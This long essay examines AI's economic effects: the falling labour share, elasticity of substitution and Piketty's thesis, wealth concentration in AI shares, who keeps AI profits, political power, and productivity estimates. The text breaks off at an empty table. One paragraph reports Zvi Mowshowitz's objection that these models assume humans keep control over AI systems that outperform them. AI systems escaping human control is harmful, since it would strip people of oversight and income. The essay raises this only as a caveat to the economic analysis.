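In a survey of the evidence, Loukas Karabarbounis found that by 2022 the American labour share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression (quoted in Jayakumar, *Capital versus Labor Share of Income*, 2026). He also documents declines in other countries and considers changes in technology and in the markets for products, labour and capital.

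Market power alone could produce a fall in the labour share of the size observed. A company with costs of $100, of which $65 is labour, has a labour share of 65 percent if competition forces it to sell at cost. If its rivals disappear and it can charge $120, the share drops to 54 percent, although it has bought no machines and cut nobody's pay. Economists disagree about how much such markups have risen. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that growing market power did little to explain the change in the American wage structure, which is a separate question from how much income goes to profits.

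Weaker unions would have a similar effect, because workers who cannot bargain collectively get less of the company's profit. Trade can also lower labor's share. If a shoe company moves its sewing to Vietnam and keeps the brand at home, the American accounts no longer include the sewing wages but still include the profits. Housing affects measures of the whole economy but cannot explain the 52.8 percent figure, which excludes owner-occupied homes.

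Automation is the most relevant to AI of the older causes of the long decline in the labour share. In the task model, an industry's labour share falls when machines take over tasks from workers, and American firms have been moving tasks to machines for decades. The decline may therefore be partly evidence of what AI could do, but it is not evidence that AI has hurt workers.

Some economists think AI is already moving income from wages to capital. S&P Global (2026) reports that technological change, particularly the spread of AI, has been a leading contributor to this shift since the pandemic. An economist at Navy Federal Credit Union told S&P that companies were shifting towards capital and that the returns were going mostly to shareholders. James Knightley of the bank ING said AI had allowed many firms to delay or reduce hiring.

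The amounts involved seem too small for AI to be the main cause of the fall in the labour share. Buying a chip lowers that share only once somebody profits from it, and so far the clearest profits are the suppliers'. If suppliers kept half of this year's $600 billion as profit, and all of that profit was new since 2024 and stayed in the United States, the extra $300 billion would lower employees' share of gross income by about half a point. The actual fall was 1.8 points between 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. These assumptions are generous, although they leave out profits from selling AI services. Even the large pay losses that Edlich and Slok estimated, $28 billion a year, are less than a tenth of one percent of national income.

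The New York Fed (2026) compared the fall in workers' share of income since the pandemic with the falls of the 2000s. The share moved with the business cycle in much the same way in both periods, and shifts of activity within the economy contributed about as much. The comparison gives no sign of a new kind of decline, though it does not rule out a contribution from AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, quotes Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who thinks the productivity gains so far came before AI.

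### Pay and productivity since 1973

In the report with the 97 million jobs figure, Sanders's staff make a stronger claim than that workers get a smaller share. They say the average worker's real weekly wage has fallen since 1973 even though productivity has risen hugely, and they take this as a warning about who will gain from AI.

The labour share can be used to check this, because it equals real hourly pay divided by productivity, as long as both are measured using the prices of what businesses produce. Output per hour is now roughly two and a half times what it was in 1973. If real hourly pay had not risen since then, the labour share would have fallen by 60 percent. Even from its all-time peak of 66.2 percent, it would have fallen to about 26 percent, half its actual level of 52.8 percent. Average hourly compensation has therefore at least doubled by this measure.

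The staff's statement can still be true of a narrower group. Claims that weekly pay has fallen usually rely on a series that covers production workers and other non-managers. It leaves out health insurance and other benefits, which have become a bigger part of pay, and it counts a shorter working week as lower pay. It also adjusts for consumer prices, which have risen faster than the prices of business output. Average compensation includes surgeons and chief executives, whose pay has grown much faster than a typical worker's. So ordinary workers' pay did fall well behind productivity, but much of the gap is between highly paid workers and the rest, and taking money from the owners of capital would not close that part.

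More recent data show a smaller gap between productivity and pay, with clearer causes. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, productivity in the business sector was 20.2 percent higher in the second quarter of 2026 than in 2017, while real hourly compensation was 9.5 percent higher. About 70 percent of the difference comes from the falling labour share. The rest comes from consumer prices rising faster than the prices of business output, by about 36 percent compared with 32.5 percent. Over the last four quarters of that period, productivity grew 2.1 percent and real hourly compensation fell 0.2 percent.

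Employees received 58 percent of gross domestic income in 1980 and 51.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Axios calculated the difference as about $2 trillion a year, or $12,000 per worker. The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation assumes that the economy would be just as large if the share had never fallen. The $12,000 is also an average, so a cashier would have received that much only if employers had divided the money equally.

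### A formula for the split

Whether AI pushes the labour share much lower depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. Economists often describe the relationship with the constant-elasticity production function

Y = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and σ is the elasticity. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of capital in production. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but its limit as σ approaches 1 is Y = K^a × L^(1−a).

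In a competitive market, a machine earns what it adds to output, which economists call its marginal product, and so does a worker. Differentiating the formula with respect to K and L gives the return on capital, r, and the wage, w:

r = a(Y/K)^(1/σ)

w = (1−a)(Y/L)^(1/σ)

Total capital income is rK and total labour income is wL. Dividing one by the other, Y drops out and leaves

rK / wL = [a / (1−a)] × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ).

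Adding capital increases its owners' share of income if σ is above 1 and shrinks it if σ is below 1, because the exponent is then negative.

In an economy where capital receives 40 percent of income, the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Suppose capital per worker then rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.067 and capital's share drops to about 6 percent. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten and capital's share rises to about 68 percent.

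| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share after a tenfold rise in capital per worker | After a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 68% | 87% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 87% | 99% |

Wages rise in the first three cases and stay level in the last, so the table shows how income is divided between wages and capital, not whether workers become poorer.

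American workers have far more capital per head than in 1960. If the elasticity σ is below 1, as most studies find, that should have raised the labour share. The share fell instead, so something else must have more than offset the effect, such as market power, trade, or automation that raised the weight a. When a machine takes over tasks from people, capital becomes more important in production even if it is no easier to substitute for labour elsewhere. AI could lower the labour share by raising a or by raising σ. The more dramatic predictions depend on a higher σ, but a critic who expects only moderate progress in AI can rely on a higher a.

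### Piketty's thesis and its revival

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality keeps growing from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute heavily or something like a major war destroys fortunes. The rich save more of their income than the poor. They also earn higher returns, partly because they can pay for better managers. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010 the American universities with the biggest endowments earned the best returns.

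As capital accumulates, its owners' share of income rises only if the return on each unit doesn't fall too much. Piketty's argument therefore requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1, which he believed had been normal for centuries.

Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about that. They compare capital to water in a desert where a few people own all the oases. One owner who digs a new well earns more, but if all of them keep digging until water is plentiful, its price falls by more than the quantity rises. The owners together then earn less than before, and the gains go to everyone who drinks the water.

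Their best evidence is a 2019 review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, in which Michael Knoblach and colleagues found that capital has not been easy to substitute for labour in the United States. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval found similar results for individual firms and industries. Samuel Bentolila and Gilles Saint-Paul found that among countries with similar technology, capital tends to receive a smaller share of income in those with more capital per worker, as expected if the elasticity of substitution is below 1.

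Most innovations save labour, which also suggests that labour has been the bottleneck. Trammell and Patel imagine a company with a hundred workers and a thousand robots that can do the same jobs. Making the robots 1 percent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent more efficient, so inventors in such an economy would concentrate on saving capital instead.

Piketty's main evidence to the contrary comes from Britain and France. In the middle of the twentieth century, both had less capital relative to output than before or since. An elasticity below 1 would have made capital's share of income higher, but it was lower. Trammell and Patel note that both countries regulated capital unusually tightly in those years. They also cite Matthew Rognlie, who found that the pattern reverses after correcting for depreciation and price changes and excluding housing.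 Two countries in an exceptional period are weak evidence against 77 studies, and Trammell and Patel have the stronger case about the past.

They apply the same reasoning to the future. Capital has been self-limiting because it needed people to operate it. Under full automation, robots can operate, repair and build other robots, so another robot remains useful however many there already are. The economy then moves to the bottom row of the table, and as capital accumulates, its share of income approaches 100 percent. Piketty's mechanism would then start to work, though his critics have explained why it never did in the past. The historical estimates can't refute this, because they all come from economies in which machines needed people.

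Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. For 75 years they have grown faster than rich countries on average, mainly by importing equipment and methods that made their plentiful labour more productive. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have pointed out that this would stop working once capital can produce without labour. A country's relative income would then depend largely on how much capital it started with, although cheap energy or useful minerals might still help it catch up a little.

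### Why the share might stop short of 100 percent

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may make it easier to substitute capital for labour and raise the capital share. He objects that Trammell and Patel jump from easier substitution straight to an economy without labour. A rise in the capital share from 30 to 70 percent would transform society, he argues, but workers would still matter to production, and ordinary economics would still apply to them.

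Albrecht sees two ways this could happen. One is that machines become perfect substitutes for people in everything. He says this would make labour worthless, but that overstates the effect, because a worker with a perfect robot substitute still earns what the robot costs to rent. Wages would approach zero only if robots became nearly free. In the formula, the labour share approaches zero only if capital keeps growing.

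The other way income could move to capital is for capital to grow without limit while people still have some advantages. Investors will keep adding capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and reward them for waiting. Albrecht puts that reward at 3 to 5 percent a year. Once the return no longer covers both, investors replace what wears out and spend the rest.

The production function shows when this happens. As capital per worker grows without limit, its marginal product approaches

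zero if σ is 1 or less, and

a^(σ/(σ−1)) if σ is greater than 1.

Accumulation always stops eventually if the elasticity is low. If the elasticity is high, the return has a floor, and accumulation can continue indefinitely only if that floor is above the hurdle.

Fixed assets in the United States are worth roughly 3.4 times annual output. If capital receives 40 percent of income, its gross return is 0.40/3.4, or about 11.8 percent a year. Depreciation takes about 17 percent of gross income, which is about 5 percent of the value of the assets. If investors also require 4 percent a year for waiting, they need a gross return of at least 9 percent, ignoring taxes and risk.

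If the elasticity rises to 2, the floor is 40 percent of the starting return, or 4.7 percent, which is well below the hurdle. Capital per worker would grow to about 2.7 times its present level and then stop, with capital receiving 52 percent of income. The tenfold rise in the earlier example would not happen, because it would push the return down to 6.9 percent, below the hurdle. This is the kind of intermediate outcome that Albrecht says Trammell and Patel ignore.

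But the answer is sensitive to the assumptions. With the other numbers unchanged, the floor rises above the hurdle once the elasticity exceeds about 4.4, which is far above any credible estimate for the past but also far from perfect substitution. If the elasticity stays at 2 but AI doubles what any given mix of machines and people can produce, the floor doubles to 9.4 percent and capital grows without limit. These numbers support Albrecht's more modest point that a rising capital share can level off, but not his description of the economy without labour as a knife-edge case.

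The same calculation weakens one of Trammell and Patel's arguments about the past. They say that if capital had been a good substitute for labour, it could have sustained growth by itself, and each new technology might have permanently raised the growth rate. Rich economies have instead grown fairly steadily for centuries. With these figures, steady growth rules out an elasticity above 4.4 but not one of 1.5, which would have been enough for Piketty's argument.

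Albrecht adds that rapid progress raises the hurdle. A chip loses value when a better one appears, even if it still works, and its owner has to recover that loss before making a profit. If capital as a whole lost 10 percent of its value a year instead of 5, the hurdle would be 14 percent, higher than today's return. The higher hurdle should slow capital accumulation while AI is improving quickly. It offers less protection in the long run, because machines become obsolete more slowly once progress slows, and the economy would keep the capabilities it had gained. Scarce land or energy would be a more durable limit, since robots cannot make more land.

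### Work that people want from people

People might also keep some of the work even if machines could do all of it. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in January 2026 that people will keep valuing what other people do and make, and will create new jobs around that preference. For example, audiences still buy concert tickets, though recordings have been able to replace live musicians for a century.

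In the model, work that people want only from a person keeps the elasticity from becoming infinite, because a robot's performance is a different product. Such work could also set a minimum for the labour share. If people spent a fifth of all income on these services, and the services needed little equipment, workers would receive about a fifth of income however good the machines became.

The floor could be much lower if the owners of capital save most of their income, as the very rich tend to. If they saved 70 percent and spent a fifth of the rest on human services, only 6 percent of their income would reach workers. Thompson gives a good reason to doubt that human work will disappear, but little reason to expect it to support a large middle class.

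Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, objects that these debates assume, often without saying so, that people would stay in control of systems that outperform them at every task and that property rights would survive the arrival of such systems. If either assumption fails, no one can work out from an elasticity of substitution who will end up with the income. His objection applies equally to Albrecht's levelling-off and to Trammell and Patel's endpoint, and it bases the case for restraint on safety rather than economics.

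Forecasters disagree about how soon this could matter. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong forecasting record, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, and AI has advanced quickly since, so some members might now choose earlier dates. Full automation is harder because it also requires machines that can rewire a house or bathe a patient as cheaply as a person can.

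## Who owns AI and receives its profits

A shift of income from wages to capital makes incomes less equal only because some people own far more capital than others. Suppose the richest 1 percent receive 30 percent of all capital income and 10 percent of all labour income. Their share of total income is then

0.30 × capital share + 0.10 × labour share.

If the top 1 percent receive 30 percent of capital income and 10 percent of labour income, and national income is split 40 percent to capital and 60 percent to labour, they receive 18 percent of the total. Moving ten points of national income from labour to capital raises their share to 20 percent, because they gain three points as owners and lose one as earners. In an economy with an income of $33 trillion, those two points are worth $660 billion a year.

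The effect could be larger for AI. Capital income includes the value homeowners get from living in their own homes, which is spread fairly widely. If all the extra capital income went to shareholders, and the top 1 percent owned half of all shares, the same shift would raise the top 1 percent's share of income by four percentage points.

Extra income turns into wealth slowly. If the top 1 percent saved half of that $660 billion, they would add about 0.5 percent a year to the roughly $60 trillion they already own. Rising share prices add to wealth much faster. A company that investors expect to earn $10 billion a year forever is worth $200 billion to people who want a 5 percent return. If they come to expect $15 billion, its value rises to $300 billion before it has earned any of the extra money.

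Wealth can therefore become more concentrated even when income does not. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that real median family income rose 7 percent between the two surveys while the mean fell 6 percent, so income inequality decreased slightly. Much of the fall in the mean may be because the 2022 survey measured income from 2021, when many rich people sold shares at a large profit.

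### Who owns American wealth and shares

The Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts are the best regular figures on ownership. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* (2026), the Fed builds them by combining quarterly totals for the whole economy with a detailed survey of families that it runs every three years. The table gives the figures for the second quarter of 2026. The wealth figures come from Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026), and the figures for shares come from International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026) and Liverance's *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (2026). The two middle figures for shares were calculated by subtracting one published figure from another.

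| Households | Share of all household wealth | Share of company shares and mutual funds |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 32.5% | 50.9% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | about 37% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | about 11% |
| Bottom 50% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The top 1 percent's share of wealth is the highest since the series began in 1989. The bottom half held 3.5 percent in 1989 and peaked at 4.1 percent in 1992. Its share fell below 1 percent after the housing crash and has only partly recovered.

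Ownership is very uneven even within the top 1 percent. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, reports that the richest 0.1 percent, about 137,000 households, are worth an average of $204 million each. They hold $16.2 trillion in shares and funds, about a quarter of the total. That is almost as much as the rest of the top 1 percent holds, though that group has nine times as many households.

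About 58 percent of households owned shares in 2022, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, and the other 42 percent owned none, according to Axios' *A record share of U.S. households now own stocks* (2023). Gallup also found 58 percent when it surveyed adults in April 2026, which The Motley Fool describes as the first meaningful decline in a decade. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports that only 19 percent of families owned individual shares in 2025, with a typical holding of $30,000. If share prices rise by 20 percent, a family with that holding gains $6,000, while an average household in the top 0.1 percent, with more than half its assets in shares, gains over $20 million.

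These figures somewhat overstate the concentration, because Liverance's 88 percent for the top tenth leaves out retirement accounts. Many middle-class families own Nvidia or Microsoft stock mainly through these accounts. Including them would noticeably raise the middle groups' share but do little for the bottom half, whose wealth is mostly in mortgaged homes.

### The largest fortunes

The French economist Gabriel Zucman told Krugman (2026), in *Talking Again With Gabriel Zucman*, that American billionaires own about 7 percent of the country's wealth, up from about 1 percent in 1980. The 20 richest families own 2 to 2.2 percent of it, equal to 12 or 13 percent of a year's GDP. The second percentage is much larger because total household wealth is more than five times GDP, up from 2 to 2.5 times in 1980.

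The wealth of the very richest has recently grown faster. According to Quartz, Zucman found that the richest 0.00001 percent, now 19 households, held 0.1 percent of American wealth in 1982, 1.2 percent in 2023 and 1.8 percent in 2024. NextDraft's *Great Expectations, Harsh Calculations* quotes his worldwide figures from the *New York Times*, which show billionaires' combined wealth rising from $4.5 trillion fifteen years ago to $14.2 trillion in 2024 and $20.1 trillion now.

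But wealth was becoming more concentrated long before modern AI. In *We Need to Tax Billionaires*, slides for a London lecture, Zucman (2026) calculated that the wealth of the world's richest 0.0001 percent had grown 7.5 percent a year since 1987 after inflation, while average wealth grew 2.5 percent. At those rates, the wealth of the richest group would multiply by about 17 over 39 years, and average wealth by 2.6. Zucman blames policy for much of this in the United States, including the cut in the top income tax rate from 70 percent in 1981 to 28 percent after the 1986 reform.

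The families at the top also change. Someone who founded a successful company in 2010 joins the group, and an heir who sold too early drops out. Comparing the top 19 households in 1982 with the top 19 today therefore shows how large the biggest fortunes have become, but not how any one family's wealth changed.

### Gains before a company lists

Early investors and employees can make enormous gains from an AI company before the public can buy its shares. OpenAI and Anthropic both reached valuations of hundreds of billions of dollars as private companies. American rules have long limited most private share offerings to institutions and people with high incomes or a net worth of at least $1 million, not counting their home.

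Private investors who buy into a company when it is worth $10 billion make 50 times their money if it lists at $500 billion. Someone who buys on the first day of trading makes the same return only if the company reaches $25 trillion. Ordinary savers can therefore earn good returns from the stock market as a whole even though most of the gain from a particular company has already gone to a few people.

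Elon Musk, the most visible example, became the world's first trillionaire when SpaceX began trading in June 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026). Only part of his fortune comes from AI, because SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite internet business.

Winners such as SpaceX make private investing look better than it is. Most start-ups never produce such returns, and many lose all their investors' money, so the average private investor does far worse than Musk's backers. Ordinary savers also own parts of some private AI companies indirectly. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and anyone with a fund that tracks the American market owns some of Microsoft. Private markets probably increase the concentration of AI wealth, but lists of the most successful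 deals cannot show by how much.

### How much AI share prices have added

Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise in the top 1 percent's share mainly to three years of stock market gains. The economist Mark Zandi gave CBS News a similar explanation, and the network attributed a large part of the market's 2025 rise to investment in AI. Neither outlet estimates how much AI alone contributed to the increase in the top 1 percent's share.

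American households have about $186 trillion of wealth, of which the top 1 percent own about $60.5 trillion, or 32.5 percent. Suppose hopes for AI have added $10 trillion to the value of the shares that households hold directly, and the top 1 percent own 51 percent of that gain. Without it, they would have $55.4 trillion out of $176 trillion, or 31.5 percent. By this rough calculation, the AI boom would account for one percentage point of their share of wealth.

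That is a lot of money, similar to the entire 0.8-point rise from the third quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. It also means wealth would be almost as concentrated without the boom.

The result could be too low. Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that the Fed assumes in its accounts that every group holds the same mix of shares, so the accounts cannot show whether the richest own more AI stocks than others. Founders and early employees of technology companies surely do. If the top 1 percent received 70 percent of the $10 trillion instead of 51 percent, the boom would account for about two points. Zwick also thinks that the widening gap within the top 1 percent may come from shocks specific to these years and might not last.

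### Automation and the return on wealth

In *Uneven Growth* (2022), the economists Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo explain how automation could make wealth permanently more concentrated. In many standard models, higher returns to owners cannot cause this because they are temporary. People save more and firms add machines until the return falls back to its old level, and in the long run the benefit goes to wages.

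Moll, Rachel and Restrepo drop the assumption that families keep their fortunes forever. In their model, each fortune has some chance of disappearing every year, perhaps because an heir wastes it or a business fails, and someone new has to start saving from scratch. Savings therefore never rise enough to push the return on wealth all the way back to its earlier level. Owners of wealth go on earning more, and because capital stays expensive, workers gain less from the new technology and their wages can even stagnate.

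The higher return also changes how wealth is distributed among the owners. In a simple version, every fortune starts at the same size, grows μ percent a year faster than the economy, and has a p percent chance of ending each year. The few that survive for a long time become very large. The fraction of people with more than x times the starting amount is

x^(−p/μ),

and the richest fraction q of the population own

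q^(1 − μ/p)

of all the wealth, as long as μ is smaller than p. This pattern is a Pareto distribution, which describes real fortunes quite well.

Suppose fortunes have a 4 percent chance of ending each year, so that they last 25 years on average. If they grow 2 percent a year faster than the economy, the richest 1 percent own 0.01^0.5, or 10 percent, of the wealth. If they grow 3 percent faster, the richest 1 percent own 0.01^0.25, or 32 percent. One extra percentage point of growth triples their share, although nobody in this example has more talent or better investments than anyone else.

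The model depends on automation having raised returns, but interest on government bonds fell for decades before its recent rise. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo answer that bond yields are the wrong measure because returns on productive business capital moved differently. They extend the model to include both kinds of asset and conclude that automation explains part of the rise in inequality. A high return doesn't prove that automation caused it, because lower taxes and market power can also raise the return that owners keep.

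*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) builds on this mechanism by letting some households earn better returns than others. Returns typically differ from the average by about five percentage points, and a household that is five points ahead this year is still about 2.5 points ahead eight years later. The top 1 percent ends up with about 24 percent of wealth, less than in the United States. The spread in returns affects the final distribution more than any other assumption, so differences in access to investments such as private AI companies could be very important.

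Wossnig also separates the return on robots, which anyone can build more of, from the fee that the owner of an AI system can charge for its use. In his main scenario, these fees equal about an eighth of output. Many of the owners live in the United States, where the problem is how unequally Americans share the fees. A country such as Britain, which buys its AI from abroad, pays the fees to foreign owners as licence payments, and foreigners gradually come to own about 70 percent of its capital stock. These numbers depend on assumptions about how much AI companies can charge, which nobody yet knows.

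In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) describes a scenario in which automation reduces how much households can consume. In that scenario, ownership is concentrated, workers have poor chances of retraining, and machines quickly make older equipment worthless. Households consume more when ownership is broader, productivity gains are larger and equipment lasts longer. Bayraktar's rough comparison with American data puts the United States near the threshold at which household consumption would fall.

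The two scenarios differ in several assumptions at once, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about ownership than it may seem. Reversing the retraining assumption alone also raises consumption substantially. The model also uses "concentrated ownership" in an unusual sense, to mean that profits go to no domestic household. An American billionaire, by contrast, is a household and spends at least some of his income at home.

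### Who keeps the value that AI creates

Suppose an insurer pays its staff $100 to process a batch of claims, and an AI system can do the work for a fee of $10. Perhaps $6 of the fee covers computing, and much of that goes to the company that designed the chips. The insurer keeps the other $90 at first. Once rival insurers buy the same system, they compete by cutting premiums, and most of the $90 goes to policyholders. The staff have lost $100 in wages, but the AI industry has received only $10 in revenue, and less in profit.

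Large job losses from AI would not necessarily produce equally large fortunes for its owners. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. AI companies might keep more if customers cannot switch to a competitor.

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* why customers might end up with few choices. Training a leading model costs a huge amount, while serving one more customer costs little. If training costs $5 billion and each unit of use costs $1, a company that sells one billion units has an average cost of $6 per unit. A company that sells ten billion has an average cost of $1.50, so it can undercut its smaller rival and still make money. The larger company also collects more data about what users want and can use the same model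 for many products.

The same cost structure can also ruin the companies. If two of them have equally good models, each gains by undercutting the other until the price approaches $1, and neither recovers its $5 billion. Prices have fallen extremely fast. Wossnig cites an estimate by Dave Friedman, a critic of taxes on AI use, that the price of a token, the small piece of text companies charge for, has been falling by a factor of roughly 200 a year. Such estimates usually compare models of equal ability, so customers who always want the newest model save much less.

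Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it even harder to charge high prices. They trail the best closed models by months, so the developer of a closed model can charge a premium only for what open models can't yet do. For many office tasks, open models are already good enough. Most hyperscalers are also still spending more than their operations bring in. A company with negative cash flow may become very profitable later, but its investors have not yet received the profits they expect.

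Chip designers have done much better. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, has reported gross margins above 70 percent, meaning that its products cost less than 30 cents to make per dollar of sales. Its success has given its largest customers a strong reason to design their own chips, as Alphabet and Amazon do, so these margins may not last either.

Competition between developers is less of a threat to shareholders of a company that owns every stage of the supply chain. Alphabet designs chips, runs data centres, trains the Gemini models and sells them inside its own products. It also owns part of Anthropic, which rents computing from it. Korinek and Vipra worry about this vertical integration because a company that supplies its rivals can favour its own model. Even if the supplier treats its rivals fairly, money that one developer loses can come back to the same shareholders as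 data-centre revenue.

Some workers also share in the profits. Leading AI researchers receive pay packages worth many millions of dollars, largely in shares. They are too few to affect the national labour share much, and many of them appear among the rich shareholders in the Distributional Financial Accounts.

For now, valuations support the critics' argument better than profits do. Owners of AI companies have become much richer because investors expect future profits, while competition passes much of the current value to customers. If training costs keep rising until only one or two companies can afford to train the next model, customers could become much worse off.

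### What a fall in AI share prices would do

Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that shares made up a record 33 percent of American household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent in early 2000, during the internet boom.

If a collapse in AI shares pulled the whole market down by a third, households would lose about $21 trillion on the shares they hold directly. The top 1 percent would lose about half of that, or $8 million per household on average, while the bottom half would lose an average of about $1,900 per household. Wealth inequality would fall by the usual measures, because the top 1 percent's share of national wealth would drop from 32.5 to about 30 percent and the bottom half's would rise slightly, to 2.5 percent.

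The housing crash had the opposite effect because poorer families buy homes with borrowed money. A family with a $200,000 house and a $180,000 mortgage has $20,000 of wealth in it, which a 10 percent fall in the price wipes out.

Retirement savers would be in between. About 61 percent of adults have a retirement account, according to a Federal Reserve survey cited by The Motley Fool. If share prices fell by a third, a 64-year-old with $300,000, 60 percent of it in shares, would lose $60,000 shortly before needing the money. A 30-year-old would lose much less and could buy cheap shares for decades. Traditional pensions promise a fixed income, so the employer bears the loss first, and taxpayers may have to pay more for the pensions of teachers and police officers.

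Workers who own no shares could still lose their jobs if share prices fell. Zandi calculated that the top tenth of earners accounted for nearly half of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025. By a common rule of thumb, people cut their yearly spending by about three cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. A $21 trillion loss would therefore cut yearly spending by around $650 billion, or 2 percent of the economy, and the businesses that lost those sales would need fewer waiters, builders and shop assistants. Data centre builders would lose work too. After the internet boom ended, American unemployment rose from about 4 percent in 2000 to more than 6 percent in 2003.

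The damage from a crash would depend partly on its cause. If AI proved less useful than investors hoped, the country would have wasted much of the money it invested. If AI remained useful but competition drove its price down, shareholders would lose and customers would gain, as users of cheap fibre-optic cable did after 2001. In both cases, builders of houses and factories would face less competition for credit, but this would help them little if they had no buyers. Critics who want lower inequality therefore have reason to be wary of hoping for a crash.

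### Wealth and political power

Krugman's concern about concentration is mainly political. *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (Krugman, 2026) rejects the idea of a simple conflict between workers and capitalists, because owners of capital differ so much. A retired nurse with a pension fund and a man with $500 billion both gain when profits rise, but only the second can afford to buy a newspaper. A falling labour share therefore does more harm than it would if all owners were alike, and Krugman thinks it is speeding up the country's slide into oligarchy.

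Zucman compares the largest fortunes with GDP for the same reason. If the 20 richest families have wealth equal to 13 percent of GDP, they could in principle buy 13 percent of everything the country produces in a year, including media companies, think tanks and election campaigns. He told Krugman that billionaires accounted for 19 percent of political spending in the 2024 federal elections, nearly three times their share of the country's wealth.

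Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a much more extreme danger in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). In his scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies then take over much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and become partners of the security services. They could punish a country or a competitor by cutting off its access to AI.

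The second step of Carvalho's argument is that the powerful have put up with democracy because, throughout history, they have needed other people to work in their businesses and fight in their armies. This need gave ordinary people bargaining power. Carvalho argues that once AI and robots can do both jobs, the elite will have no reason to pay for public schools or a basic income.

He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, and today's share prices are far from enough to bring it about. The takeover of the economy would require leading AI companies to have strong protection from competitors, and falling prices and open-weight models do not suggest that they do. The loss of bargaining power does not require that protection, but it does require machines that can replace nearly everyone. It also requires the elite to act together, though Musk and OpenAI's chief executive,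 Sam Altman, have spent years fighting in court.

The 2026 midterm elections were an early test of the AI industry's political spending. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly, that groups favouring AI safety did well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

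These results count against the simplest version of the fear, that whoever has the most money gets the laws they want. But Transformer also found that AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and a group that had backed the wrong candidates would have done badly whatever voters thought of AI. Election results also don't show any effect money has before anyone votes. For example, a legislator who has seen a colleague face $10 million of hostile advertising may quietly drop a bill.

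## How large the productivity gains are

The fortunes made from AI shares depend on expected profits that will be hard to sustain unless AI raises economic output. The size of that gain also matters for the fifth premise, that the benefits of AI do not make up for the losses. Estimates of the gain range from less than 1 percent of output over ten years to 58 percent by 2030.

### From cheaper tasks to a larger economy

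Suppose an economy spends $5 of every $100 on bookkeeping, and AI makes bookkeeping 20 percent cheaper. The same books now cost $4, which leaves $1 for something else. Productivity has risen by about 1 percent, or 5 percent times 20 percent. Economists call the general rule Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in 2024, used it to estimate what AI would add to total factor productivity over ten years:

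productivity gain = share of output in affected tasks × average cost saving.

He took the share from two earlier studies. One rated about 20 percent of tasks as exposed to AI, and the other suggested that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23 percent of those, which leaves 4.6 percent of output. For the saving, he averaged the results of early experiments. In one that Wells describes, 453 college-educated people did writing tasks from their occupations, and those who were given ChatGPT at random took 40 percent less time. The gain for customer-service staff was smaller, and the average was about 27 percent of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of such tasks, so the total saving is about 15 percent, and

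4.6% × 15% ≈ 0.7%.

That is 0.07 percentage points a year. GDP would rise by slightly more, perhaps 1 percent in total, because higher productivity encourages firms to invest. Acemoglu then cut his productivity estimate to less than 0.55 percent, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. He expected AI to save less on harder tasks, such as diagnosing a patient with unusual symptoms.

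The table reruns the calculation with other inputs, chosen only to show how the result responds.

| Inputs | Tasks exposed | Share of those worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
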